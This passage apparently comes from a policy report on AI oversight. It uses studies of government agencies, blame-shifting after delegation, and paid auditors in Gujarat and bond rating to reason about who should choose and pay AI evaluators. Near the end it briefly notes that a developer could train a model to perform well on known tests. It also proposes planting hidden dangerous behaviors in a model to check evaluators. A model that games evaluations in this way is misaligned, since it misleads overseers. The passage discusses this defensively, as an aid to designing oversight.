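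Central government kept tight control of France's regional hospital agencies, which left their managers little freedom to negotiate. But Dumond and Jourdain found that the hospital system became more cohesive, and other researchers found that services were better coordinated and that the agencies communicated better with the people affected. It seems that a new body need not fragment the work if central government keeps enough control, but its managers then lose much of the independence that was supposed to make the agency worthwhile.

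In Britain, the Office for Public Service Reform examined the executive agencies in 2002. It found that ministries and agencies had become more distant from each other and communicated less. Some agencies pursued their own targets so hard that it became difficult to coordinate policies involving several bodies, though chief executives had become more accountable for meeting those targets. The greater accountability and the poorer coordination may have the same cause. A chief executive who has to answer for a short list of targets has good reason to neglect a goal shared with another agency, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder neglects care when the bonus is for speed. Another study that Dan reviews, by Oliver James, also found that poor exchange of information hampered coordination between ministries and agencies.

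Very little of this research examines how the lack of coordination affected anyone outside government. Dan notes that the studies describe the need for coordination far more readily than the harm from its absence. Governments evidently thought the harm was real, because many later merged agencies or had them share services. Dan and colleagues report that governments seldom moved the tasks back into ministries.

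Taking tasks back might not have restored what ministries had lost. Overman argues that changing an organization's legal status does not necessarily change who holds power. He gives the example of the Dutch mining inspectorate, whose specialists would know much more than their superiors even if they worked inside the ministry. Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority applies here too. The example also suggests that researchers who study agencies may attribute to separation some information loss that comes from specialization. Even within one AI developer, the chief executive may know little of what the company's testers know.

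### What senior officials and staff reported

If fragmentation were severe, the people running governments should have noticed it. Hammerschmid, Van de Walle and colleagues analyzed survey answers from 7,247 senior officials in 20 European countries in *New Public Management reforms in Europe and their effects* (2019). The answers were collected in 2012 and 2013, and about 27 percent of the officials approached replied. A little over half of the respondents worked in agencies and other subordinate bodies, and most of the rest worked in ministries.

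The officials rated the importance of five reforms, including the creation of autonomous agencies, in their policy area. They also rated how public administration in that area had changed over the previous five years in cost and efficiency, service quality, policy coherence and coordination, and equal access to services. Hammerschmid and colleagues estimated how the reforms were related to these changes, allowing for differences between policy areas. They had predicted that creating agencies would be associated with better efficiency and worse results on all the other measures.

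Hammerschmid and colleagues found no significant relationship between creating agencies and any of the four measures. For example, officials who saw agency creation as important were no more likely than others to report better or worse coordination. Shrinking the public sector was associated with better efficiency but worse services. Contracting out was associated with better efficiency and, surprisingly, better coordination. Treating users as customers and employing staff more flexibly were associated with improvement on all four measures. The researchers therefore recommended changing how organizations work before changing their structure.

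This is some evidence against the more alarming accounts of fragmentation, but it is weaker than the size of the survey suggests. On average the officials rated the creation of agencies as unimportant, and Hammerschmid and colleagues think this is because most agencies had already been created. A country that broke up its ministries in 1990 could have had poor coordination ever since, and its officials would truthfully report no change in the last five years. Those five years also included the financial crisis, when governments were reorganizing to save money. Each official rated both the reforms and their results, so an official who disliked a reform could have marked down both.

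Doberstein (2022), in *Assessing the Promise and Performance of Agencies in the Government of Canada*, used a 2017 survey of 169,703 federal employees in 86 organizations to compare people in agencies with similar people in departments. Agency staff generally reported less freedom and less scope for new ideas, the opposite of what supporters of agencies had predicted. The exceptions were regulatory agencies and the agencies that answer directly to parliament, such as the Auditor General's office.

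Those exceptions are the bodies most like an independent AI evaluator or authorizer, so Doberstein's result is mildly encouraging for the AI proposals. But it concerns how employees felt about their work, and staff can feel free and inventive in an office that makes poor decisions. The part of Overman's dissertation that followed people over time is less encouraging. Overman compared agency staff with ministry staff in three organizations and found that people became less satisfied with their organization after it became an agency. Meijer reports that they disliked the emphasis on results and worried about their careers. Poor career prospects would be a serious problem for a public AI evaluator, which has to compete with developers for a small number of specialists.

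### Who reads the accounts

Reformers offered agency managers more freedom in return for explaining their results more fully. Limited evidence suggests that managers did so. Dan examined 28 studies closely and counts seven with findings on accountability or transparency in the main discussion, but the conclusion lists eight, six that found improvement and two that found decline. By either count, most of the 28 had no such findings.

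The improvements were mostly in reporting. Pollitt and colleagues studied prisons, forestry, weather forecasting and social security in Finland, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain, and found that annual reports had become easier to understand. But in Austria, Greiling found that agencies kept some spending outside the normal budget and that parliament had lost some control over them. Flanders had so many kinds of agency that outsiders had trouble seeing how government worked.

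In all four countries that Pollitt and colleagues studied, agencies published more performance figures, but ministries made little use of them to steer the agencies. The Flemish parliament's evaluation of six agencies' performance contracts found that the contracts played only a limited part in control. Similarly, a law requiring AI developers to publish long test reports could improve reporting without leading to more action if no official has the time or authority to respond.

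Accountability also varied too much to say in general that agencies are more or less accountable than departments. *Accountability after structural disaggregation* (2015) surveyed 342 agencies in six countries to test the expectation that performance indicators, audits and financial incentives would replace older forms of control. It found four different arrangements. An agency's arrangement depended mainly on its country's administrative system and on the type of agency, and less on its policy field. Two governments could therefore use the same design for an AI evaluator and have quite different relations between the evaluator and its ministry.

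Some agencies have also tried explaining themselves to people other than ministers. Dan and colleagues describe charters that set out users' rights, advisory panels of citizens and interest groups, and public comparisons with similar organizations. These can provide accountability where a minister no longer answers for an agency's daily work and parliament cannot question the agency itself. They can also benefit the agency, because publishing good results and keeping influential groups on its panels builds a reputation that helps it win new tasks and resist criticism. Dan and colleagues thought too little was known about the effects to draw firm conclusions.

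Britain's Parliament had a better opportunity to scrutinize executive agencies, because annual performance reviews allowed members to examine them in detail and deal directly with their chief executives. In the Netherlands, however, Overman observes that agencies produce many reports and evaluations that attract little interest, and that politicians pay far less attention to the day the government presents its accounts than to the day it presents its budget.

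Overman doubts that more reports would help and, drawing on behavioral research, suggests that managers act more responsibly when they expect to give an account to someone they believe is expert enough to judge it and has a right to ask for it. An AI authorizer set up by law would have that right. Whether developers' engineers would see its staff as competent judges depends on whom it can hire.

### Rare failures and good decisions

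The British procurement figures show how hard it is to apply any of these measures to safety. Agencies took 256 days on average to choose a supplier, and comparable bodies took 209. Cingolani and Fazekas count the longer wait as worse performance, which is reasonable for office supplies. But if an authorizer spent an extra 47 days on a dangerous AI model, the number of days would not show whether it was wasting time or reading the evidence properly.

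Serious failures are also too rare for samples of this size to show which arrangement prevents them better. Suppose an agency responsible for safety allowed a disaster once every 1,000 years on average, and a better division of tasks would halve that rate. If all 99 agencies in the procurement study had done such work for all 11 years, they would have accumulated 1,089 agency-years of experience. The chance of seeing no disaster in that time would be 34 percent at the higher rate and 58 percent at the lower rate, so a clean record would be only weak evidence for either arrangement.

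Surveys have the same weakness. An official asked about the last five years will probably rate a body well even if it approved several dangerous products that happened not to cause a disaster. Country rankings have this weakness too, because one catastrophe in twenty years barely changes an average of the quality of routine services, even if it does more harm than all the savings were worth.

Researchers could avoid this problem by studying decisions instead of disasters. They could retest a sample of products that an evaluator had passed to count the dangers it had missed, retest rejected products to count the false alarms, and check how often an authorizer had overruled a warning. None of the researchers who compared agencies with ministries did this, and few of the agencies they studied made such decisions.

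## Studies of who is blamed when a task is delegated

In the summer of 2009, Germany's railway authority banned about 380 of Berlin's S-Bahn commuter trains because the company running them had not done the weekly wheel checks the authority ordered after a derailment that May. The Local, a news site, reported that all four of the company's bosses were suspended that week. The opposition wanted the city to cancel the company's €225 million-a-year contract. The city's head of transport said he was "astounded" and considered a fine.

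The city had delegated the running of the trains to the company, which knew the rule and was responsible for the checks. The company therefore controlled the cause of the failure, and it was fair to blame it. Suppose instead that the company had done every check, and the wheels had cracked because the city had insisted on a cheaper type against the company's advice. City officials could still have blamed the company, and many passengers would have believed them, but this would have been blame shifting.

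A proper transfer of responsibility moves both the blame for a failure and the power to prevent it. Most transfers are partial, because the body that delegates a task usually keeps control of the budget, the standard or the choice of delegate. This is why people could argue over who was at fault when Britain's home secretary dismissed the head of the Prison Service in 1995.

### Why officials might want someone else to blame

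Hood's account of how officials avoid blame, set out most fully in *The Blame Game* (2011), starts from the observation that people react more strongly to failure than to success. *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure* (James, Jilke and colleagues, 2016) cites evidence that English voters punish local politicians for poor services more than they reward them for good ones.

Suppose a service is as likely to fail as to succeed, and a minister gains one point of popularity if it succeeds but loses three if it fails. The minister loses one point on average. If an agency takes half the credit and half the blame, the minister's average loss falls to half a point, even though the service is no better.

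Hood used the term "agency strategies" for arrangements in which politicians hand the management of a service to an agency or contractor, which can then take the blame if the service fails. He also argued that the more organizations take part in a service, the less blame each tends to get. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) distinguish steps people take in advance to avoid blame from their reactions once they are blamed.

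It is hard to prove that a minister created an agency to avoid blame, since ministers can always say that they wanted better management. But delegation can protect a government whatever its motive, as Heinkelmann-Wild, Zangl and colleagues (2021) point out in *Blame shifting and blame obfuscation*. Researchers can therefore measure whether delegation changes whom people blame without establishing why the government delegated.

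### An experiment with damaged roads

James and colleagues ran an online experiment with 1,000 people in England. Participants imagined living in Normaltown, where elected politicians used taxes to pay for street maintenance. They looked at three photographs of badly damaged roads and rated the roads below 9 out of 100 on average, so they saw the service as a failure.

The researchers then divided them at random into four groups of 250. One group learned nothing about who managed the work. Each of the other three read that the politicians themselves, the staff of a unit inside the local government, or a private company under contract managed it day to day. All the participants rated, from 0 to 100, how much the politicians were to blame for several aspects of the service, including its budget, its standards and the state of the roads.

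| What participants read | Average blame of politicians | Difference from "politicians manage the work" |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians manage the work | 80.6 | – |
| A private company manages it | 77.9 | −2.7 |
| A unit inside the local government manages it | 76.4 | −4.2 |
| Nothing about who manages it | 75.4 | −5.2 |

The 4.2-point reduction for the internal unit has a margin of error from about 0.5 to 7.8 points. The reduction for the private company could easily be due to chance. James and colleagues concluded that politicians can protect themselves from blame by delegating to public managers but not by hiring a firm, perhaps because many people in England dislike private companies running public services. Hood calls this return of blame to politicians "blame reversion".

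However, according to a note to the article, the difference between the two forms of delegation was not statistically significant, so the experiment is weak evidence that an agency protects politicians better than a contractor does. Walker, James and colleagues (2024), in *A cross-cultural replication of “citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure”*, repeated it with 3,600 people in the West, Hong Kong and South Korea, and found that contracting out did reduce blame. The effects were typically weaker in the two East Asian societies. Lee and Kim (2024), in *Where Do Citizens Place Blame for Service Delivery Failure?*, asked more than 1,500 Americans about a failed service. Respondents also blamed public bodies less when a partnership with a private firm had provided the service.

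The protection in the English experiment was small. Politicians whose staff managed the roads still got 76 points of blame out of 100, and the 4.2-point reduction was about a fifth of the standard deviation, a measure of how much the answers varied. James and colleagues argue that even a modest reduction could matter, because people seldom complain or vote in protest until they are very dissatisfied.

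Telling people that politicians had delegated management of the roads also did not reduce blame compared with telling them nothing about who managed the roads. It reduced blame only compared with telling them that politicians managed the roads themselves, which is unusual. James and colleagues looked at the websites of 20 English local governments and found that 16 described delegation to an internal unit and only one presented politicians as day-to-day managers.

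The participants also did not learn what had caused the damage. If the unit's managers had neglected repairs, the politicians deserved less blame, perhaps by more than 4.2 points. But if the politicians had refused to pay for repairs, they did not deserve the reduction. The experiment therefore shows that delegation can shift some blame, but not whether the blame shifts to those who deserve it.

Economic games have a different weakness. James and colleagues cite a game by Bartling and Fischbacher in which people who delegated an unpopular decision were blamed less for it. *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?* objects that such games never directly measure whether players think an unequal payout is blameworthy. It instead asks outside observers what they think of the person who delegated and the person who acted.

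### Tax offices, hospitals and the euro

Overman (2017), in *Autonomous Agencies, Happy Citizens?*, looked for the same effect among people who had used real services. The study combined European Social Survey answers about tax offices and the police with a survey of experts on how far 15 countries had delegated those services.

Overman tested three theories of why delegation might leave people more satisfied. An agency might respond better to its users. It might make the government's promises more credible, because politicians would find it harder to interfere for short-term gain. Or it might take the blame when people were unhappy. Overman found no support for the first two theories. But where an agency collected taxes, dissatisfied users blamed the agency and were less dissatisfied with the government than dissatisfied users elsewhere.

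This result is attractive for governments, which gained some protection from blame even though users were no happier. Whether they deserved that protection depends on what users were unhappy about. A tax agency can control how long callers wait on the telephone, but it does not set tax rates. As with Overman's other comparisons between countries, the link may also have causes other than delegation.

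In 2002, Norway's central government took over the public hospitals from the counties and put them under regional enterprises with their own boards. Mortensen (2013), in *Public sector reform and blame avoidance effects*, analyzed more than 1,200 newspaper articles about health care from before and after the reform. Newspapers blamed the central government substantially less for the hospitals' problems after the reform, even though it now owned the hospitals. The decline came with a delay, so an evaluation soon after the reform could have missed it.

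Blame can also move upward, because a manager who gains independence has a reputation to protect and may answer criticism by blaming ministers for the budget or the rules. In *Agencification and Blame Shifting*, Mortensen (2016) observed that almost all evaluations of agencies had examined whether performance improved, and none had systematically tested claims like this one. Mortensen developed a method to study how such a reform affects whom managers, ministers and members of parliament blame, and applied it to the Danish national railway from 1995 to 2007, a period that included its conversion into an independent public company.

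Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues expected the effect of delegation on blame to depend on the kind of body that receives the task. They collected 424 statements assigning responsibility for two disputed European Union policies from 348 articles in seven newspapers. In 2010, member governments rescued indebted euro countries mainly through funds that the governments controlled, and over the next year 62 percent of the statements blamed governments. From July 2012, the rescue relied more on the European Central Bank, which governments do not control. The share blaming governments fell to 34 percent, while the share blaming the bank rose from 8 to 43 percent. The total number of statements fell only from 112 to 89, a drop that could be due to chance.

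In the Mediterranean, EU member governments first relied on the EU's border agency, Frontex, and later on the Libyan coast guard. After the switch, newspapers still reported the suffering of migrants, but the number of statements blaming anyone for it fell from 164 to 59. The share that blamed governments did not change significantly (38 percent before and 31 percent after). Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues call this drop in blame "blame obfuscation." They conclude that delegating to an independent body shifts blame away from a government, whereas delegating to a body outside the government, such as a foreign force or a private firm, reduces the total amount of blame.

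Both crises had eased by the later period, which could also explain a drop in criticism. Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues reply that the two policies should then have shown the same pattern, but their patterns differed. This reply is reasonable, but the crises may have eased in different ways, and the researchers accept that they cannot rule out effects of time. Some of the blame that moved to the central bank was also deserved, because the bank decided how to carry out its own program.

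The protection from blame that delegation offers may not last. Bach and Wegrich (2019), in *The politics of blame avoidance in complex delegation structures*, studied news coverage of Berlin's transport crisis and found that the division of responsibilities spread blame over several actors. Those under attack mostly responded by blaming others. But politicians gradually moved to the center of the dispute, and their attempts to manage blame became less effective as it went on.

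### When a clear division of duties helps

Dividing duties can also help people blame the right body. If one organization both tests a product and decides whether to sell it, an outsider may never learn whether the testers missed a danger or the managers ignored their warning. Anyone can check which happened if separate bodies do the two jobs and the test report is public.

The road experiment offers some support for this. People who read that politicians managed the roads blamed the politicians about 5 points more than people who knew nothing about the management, so participants used information about who was in charge. Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues add that once a policy becomes controversial, information about who is responsible for it spreads. Politicians who misdescribe the arrangement then risk their reputations.

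For this to work, each body needs the powers, money and information to control what it answers for. For example, an inspector who isn't allowed into the workshop can't answer for worn wheels. The division of responsibility must also be public before anything goes wrong, because afterwards everyone has a reason to describe it in their own favor. And someone must answer for the choices that created the division, such as who got the task and how much money came with it. Otherwise the city in the invented version of the Berlin case could choose the cheap wheels and let the company take the blame.

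These conditions are harder to meet as the number of bodies grows. Hinterleitner, Honegger and Sager (2022), in *Blame avoidance in hard times*, cite earlier findings that governments can spread blame effectively through "fuzzy" structures. Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues argue that governments should delegate to independent or external bodies only if some other means of accountability makes up for the blame that governments escape. An investigator with access to all the bodies' records could be one such means, and would be most useful where each body knows only part of what happened.

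The law can also keep responsibility with the party that delegates a task. James and colleagues note that a public authority cannot always pass its legal liability to a contractor, and that US courts have often treated public work done by private firms as action by the state. Legislators could similarly specify that an evaluator's approval does not reduce a developer's liability.

### Developer, evaluator and authorizer

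None of these studies tested AI developers, evaluators or authorizers, so applying them to AI requires inference. Suppose criminals use a newly released model to shut down a hospital's computers. The developer's executives point out that an independent evaluator passed the model. The evaluator's staff reply that they had two weeks and were hired to test for a different kind of attack. Officials at the authorizer say the evaluator's report gave them no grounds to refuse. All three statements could be true, and each body could escape blame by citing another.

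Asking who controlled what helps to divide the blame. The developer trained the model and chose which records to share, so the evaluator's pass does not excuse a flaw that the developer's engineers knew about. The evaluator controlled how well it ran the agreed tests. Whoever set the scope of those tests should answer for what they left out, and the authorizer should answer for approving a model when it knew that nobody had tested for a serious danger. To assign blame this way, the evaluator would have to state in its report what it did not cover, and the authorizer would have to explain in writing why it approved the model despite those gaps.

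James and colleagues cite earlier research in which citizens found good news about a public service less credible from the government than from a more independent source, but believed bad news from either. If people react to AI companies in the same way, passing an outside evaluation protects a developer from blame better than passing its own tests. The developer would then have a reason to pay for the evaluation even if it had no interest in the findings.

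However, Normaltown's politicians chose to delegate, whereas the law may impose an evaluator on a developer. Those politicians are most like the government that creates the authorizer. The public may also keep blaming the developer, whatever the evaluator's report says, because the developer built the model.

The prospect of blame could also affect prevention. An authorizer that approves a model after a favorable report can cite the report in its defense, so it has less reason to read it critically, whereas it would have almost no defense if the report were unfavorable. Separation may therefore make officials more likely to act on a reported danger but less likely to look for one that the evaluator missed. The evaluator can also protect itself by agreeing to test less. The blame studies did not measure these effects, because they recorded the opinions of citizens and newspapers rather than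 how carefully officials worked.

People may also place some of the blame on the AI itself. In an experiment by Tao, Wan and Wen (2024), 1,098 Chinese citizens assigned less blame for errors in public decisions when AI had made or helped make the decision. The experiment concerned governments that use AI, not companies that sell it, but it suggests that people may be slower to look for a responsible person when a machine is involved.

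A private evaluator licensed by the government would be both independent of the government and outside it. Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues predicted that delegating to such a body would reduce both total blame and the government's share of it, but they did not test that combination.

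## Experiments on evaluators paid by those they evaluate

A testing firm that is legally separate from an AI developer may still rely on it for fees, future contracts and access to the next model, and a damaging report puts all three at risk. In *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a critique of New York's law on large AI developers, Schwab argues that this leverage is a reason not to let developers choose their assessors, which some bills would allow.

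Schwab presents an argument but no measurements. The best measurements come from pollution audits and credit ratings, two older markets in which the party being evaluated usually pays the evaluator.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1995, farmers in the Indian state of Gujarat sued the state government for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from one of the funders of the later experiment, the High Court responded by requiring polluting factories to undergo outside audits. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the plant's pollution and sent a report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

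The court had added safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their license for a false report. Still, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently did not take all the measurements.

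In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system with the regulator's help. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities to new rules for two years.

| | Old system (240 plants) | New system (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
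| Who paid | The plant | A central pool of money raised for the study |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in year 1; 35,000 to 52,500 in year 2, depending on accuracy |
| Who rechecked | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, for a random 20 percent of readings |

The colleges, which did not compete with the auditors for these plants, arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods. In the second year, the researchers paid the more accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. Near the end, the colleges also rechecked some plants under the old system without warning their auditors, so the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty under the old and new systems.

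Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while the colleges found that 59 percent did. Auditors also reported that 73 percent of plants emitted between 75 and 100 percent of the permitted level, but the colleges found only 19 percent in that range. Many auditors seem to have invented passing figures close enough to the limit to look plausible.

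The estimates for all pollutants together imply the following totals.

| System | Readings over the limit, according to colleges | Readings over the limit, according to auditors | Auditors' total as a share of colleges' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 44.3% | 15.5% | 35% |
| New | 38.5% | 33.1% | 86% |

False reports of compliance fell from about 29 in every 100 readings to about 5. The shares in the last column depend on both detection and reporting, because an auditor who never took a sample had detected nothing to report.

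In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit at a plant under the new system than at one under the old system. The result therefore did not come only from better auditors joining the new system. Some of these auditors became much more truthful when honesty no longer lost them business. This also counts against the view, which Duflo and colleagues attribute to the psychologist Max Bazerman and others, that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests cannot be impartial.

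Plants also polluted less under the new system. About six months after the last audit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system. Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough that it could be due to chance. The average also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14. They tentatively estimated the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300.

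The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made almost all of the cuts in pollution. The regulator's reluctance to act against small violations probably explains this. It threatened closure or cut off power in less than 10 percent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by up to half, but in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to cut pollution, even if its auditor reported honestly.

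### One package, several possible causes

Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central pool, the higher fee, the rechecks or the bonus. They argue that most of these would do little alone. If plants can still choose their auditors, auditors gain from a reputation for leniency even when someone else pays them. If auditors receive a higher fee but nobody rechecks their work, they can keep the extra money or share it with the plant. Randomly assigned auditors will still be tempted to make up the numbers if their fee does not cover the cost of sampling.

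The evidence on two parts of the new system, the rechecks and the accuracy bonus, is weaker. The pollution that auditors reported at plants under this system had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. Auditors under the old system also reported more accurately when a college had recently rechecked one of their plants. Both patterns suggest that rechecks and rewards for accuracy have effects of their own, but the researchers did not randomly assign the timing of the bonus or these rechecks across comparable groups.

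The old system provides some evidence on rotation, since it made plants change auditors at least every three years. The reports were still false, which is unsurprising because the plants also chose the replacements.

Gujarat later adopted the easier parts of the package. The regulator's leaders approved the changes in 2012, but 3ie reports that the changes needed the High Court's permission, which took until 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment, reports that plants pay a fixed cost. A plant's money can therefore still fund its audit, though the plant controls neither the amount nor the choice of auditor. The experiment did not test this arrangement, because the researchers had raised the audit money themselves.

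As of 2019, however, nobody was rechecking readings on site. Officials examined the auditors' reports, which might not expose a plausible invented number. 3ie suggests the reason may have been a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors. Regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh consulted on versions of the scheme but changed nothing. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that require auditors to be assigned at random and leave fees to guidelines. If an auditor's report conflicts with a government official's, the official's takes precedence.

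### Bond ratings before and after the borrower paid

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Standard & Poor's (S&P) and its rival Moody's once charged the investors who used their ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, and S&P did the same in July 1974. For about four years, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

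*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. When investors paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A change in the economy would probably have affected both agencies' ratings, so it is unlikely to explain why S&P's rose relative to Moody's.

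The average increase in S&P's ratings was about 20 percent of a category, as if S&P had moved one bond in five up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered the interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974, or more than $222,000 in 2010 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring higher fees or had lower credit quality, where the issuer had more to gain from a better rating.

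This is a much milder failure than the one in Gujarat, where auditors made up readings, but it comes closer to isolating the effect of payment. S&P was the same agency before and after the switch, and nobody introduced rechecks or began assigning raters at the same time.

Clients may have more leverage over their evaluators in AI than in the bond market. *Is there a relationship benefit in credit ratings* (2011) describes a norm under which US companies need ratings from both Moody's and S&P to reach a broad range of investors, so they cannot easily drop either. An AI developer that dislikes a testing firm's report can more easily hire another firm next time.

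Duflo and colleagues cite two later studies of credit ratings with consistent results. Strobl and Xia compared an agency that charged issuers with one that charged investors, and found that their ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the surveillance team judged complex debt more accurately than the team closer to the business. This gives some support to Holmstrom and Milgrom's idea of separating hard-to-measure work from sales within one company.

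### When a paying client does less harm

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) studied the same changes at Moody's and S&P and reached a more favorable conclusion. Companies that received more optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies tended to earn higher profits later. After the agencies began charging issuers, their ratings also became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to those of agencies paid by investors. Bonsall's explanation is that a contract with the issuer gives the agency more private information, so the higher ratings were better informed rather than too generous.

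The two accounts are hard to separate. Private information probably matters most for doubtful borrowers, so the increase for lower-quality bonds fits either account. The link with higher fees looks more like favoritism, although an agency may also do more work for a larger fee. The agencies may both learn more about their clients and become somewhat more lenient with them.

The benefit that Bonsall describes comes from information, while the harm that Jiang and colleagues describe comes from money. A law could give AI evaluators access to a developer's records without letting the developer choose or pay them. It is less certain that engineers would be as open with an inspector as with a consultant they had hired.

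Reputation may also restrain evaluators. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*, a study of credit ratings, describes the argument that an agency depends too heavily on investors' trust to risk losing it for any single fee. The study then cites work by Jiang and others as evidence that who pays still affects ratings.

Reputation had some value even in Gujarat. A companion article, *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), found that some auditors did good work while plants were hiring and paying them. These auditors appeared to earn more, though the estimates are imprecise, and their clients received fewer costly penalties. The researchers suspect that a good auditor's reputation protected selected plants from the regulator's attention. So a few honest auditors could make a living, but they did not drive out the others.

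The threat of legal punishment did not stop auditors from filing false reports. A false report could cost an auditor its license and void its reports for other plants, but almost nobody was checking. An AI evaluator would likewise have little to fear if a missed danger took years to appear, or if nobody could trace the resulting harm to a poor test.

Having someone other than the evaluated company pay the evaluator can replace one bias with another. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher yields. Some investors want those yields but face rules that make badly rated bonds expensive to hold, so they benefit from generous ratings. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that issuers shop for high ratings but argues that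 ending issuer payments would not be enough to make ratings accurate. Similarly, a government that wanted its country's AI companies to win a race could pressure an evaluator it funded.

### Who assigns, who pays and who rechecks

The evidence supports the whole Gujarat package more strongly than any one part of it. If legislators could take only one decision away from developers, the choice of evaluator would be a sensible one, because a developer that chooses its evaluator can reward leniency even if someone else pays the fee. Developers should also lose the right to renew or end the contract. They could still fund the work through a compulsory charge, provided they could not change or withhold it after a bad report. This arrangement follows from the researchers' reasoning and resembles what Gujarat adopted, but no experiment has tested it on AI evaluators.

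An assigned evaluator with a guaranteed fee has no client to please but also little reason to work hard. Someone with no stake in the first result should therefore recheck a random sample of the evaluator's work, and the evaluator should lose money or future assignments if the work was careless. Dropping these rechecks is risky, but they are the part of the arrangement that a government is most likely to drop, as Gujarat did.

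Random assignment may need adjusting for AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and most could do the same standard job. Few organizations can test the most capable AI models, and a lottery might send biologists to examine a model's hacking skills. An authorizer could instead pick the evaluator with the right expertise, though it would then need to guard against its own favoritism.

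Frequent rotation could also waste what evaluators have learned about a client. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may be better when an evaluator needs a lot of time to learn about a client, as a financial auditor does. They did not test this, but it seems likely to apply to AI, where testers need time to learn a developer's methods and records. A fixed term of several years would preserve that knowledge without making the testers depend on the developer for renewal.

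### Smoke and dangerous capabilities

The rechecks in Gujarat worked because two competent people sampling the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar numbers. Pollution varies from day to day, but when auditors' readings were consistently lower than the colleges', the likely explanation was dishonesty. The law also set a limit on how much smoke was allowed.

AI evaluators have neither advantage. Suppose one team gets a model to break into four of ten practice networks, and a second team, with more time and better instructions for the model, gets it into seven. The first team may still have been honest. A bonus for matching the second team's result could even do harm by encouraging both teams to run the same familiar tests, which might miss the same danger. Schwab adds that no authoritative standard exists for judging whether a developer's safety framework is adequate, so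 two evaluators could agree on every result and still disagree about whether the model should pass.

A factory is also already emitting pollution when it is tested, whereas a model might show a dangerous capability later, with a user more skilled or persistent than the testers. A clean air sample is decent evidence of clean air, but a failed attempt to make a model do something dangerous may only mean that the testers used the wrong method.

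Plants in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming and could turn on their filters for the day, which is one reason the colleges came unannounced. A developer could likewise train a model to do well on tests it knew about. Rechecks of AI models should therefore include tests the developer has not seen and be run on the same version of the model that people will use.

Some of an AI evaluator's work is almost as easy to recheck as a smoke reading. A second team can confirm that the first ran every test it reported, and can repeat those tests under the same conditions. This would catch invented results, the main offense in Gujarat, but not laziness in choosing tests.

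Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman that could reduce laziness among inspectors. The person in charge secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. An authorizer could have a hidden dangerous behavior planted in a copy of a model, give the copy to evaluators among their ordinary assignments, and pay more to those who found the behavior. The authorizer would know the right answer, which it seldom does with a real model, but it could plant only the kinds of danger that someone had already imagined.

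## Case histories of divided public services

The experiments on auditors changed a few rules and measured the results over a year or two. Inquiries into failed public services cover far fewer organizations, but in much more detail. Investigators can often establish who knew about a danger, whom they told and who had the power to act.

Inquiries cannot show how often separation fails, because they happen only after something has gone wrong. Suppose 3 in every 100 divided services suffer a disaster, and so do 3 in every 100 undivided ones. Someone who read only the inquiries into the divided services would probably find misunderstandings between organizations in each, and might blame the division even though it had not made disasters more common. A case is more informative if investigators can compare the division with other possible causes, or if a government later rejoined the functions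 and the record shows whether the failures stopped.

### The escape from Parkhurst

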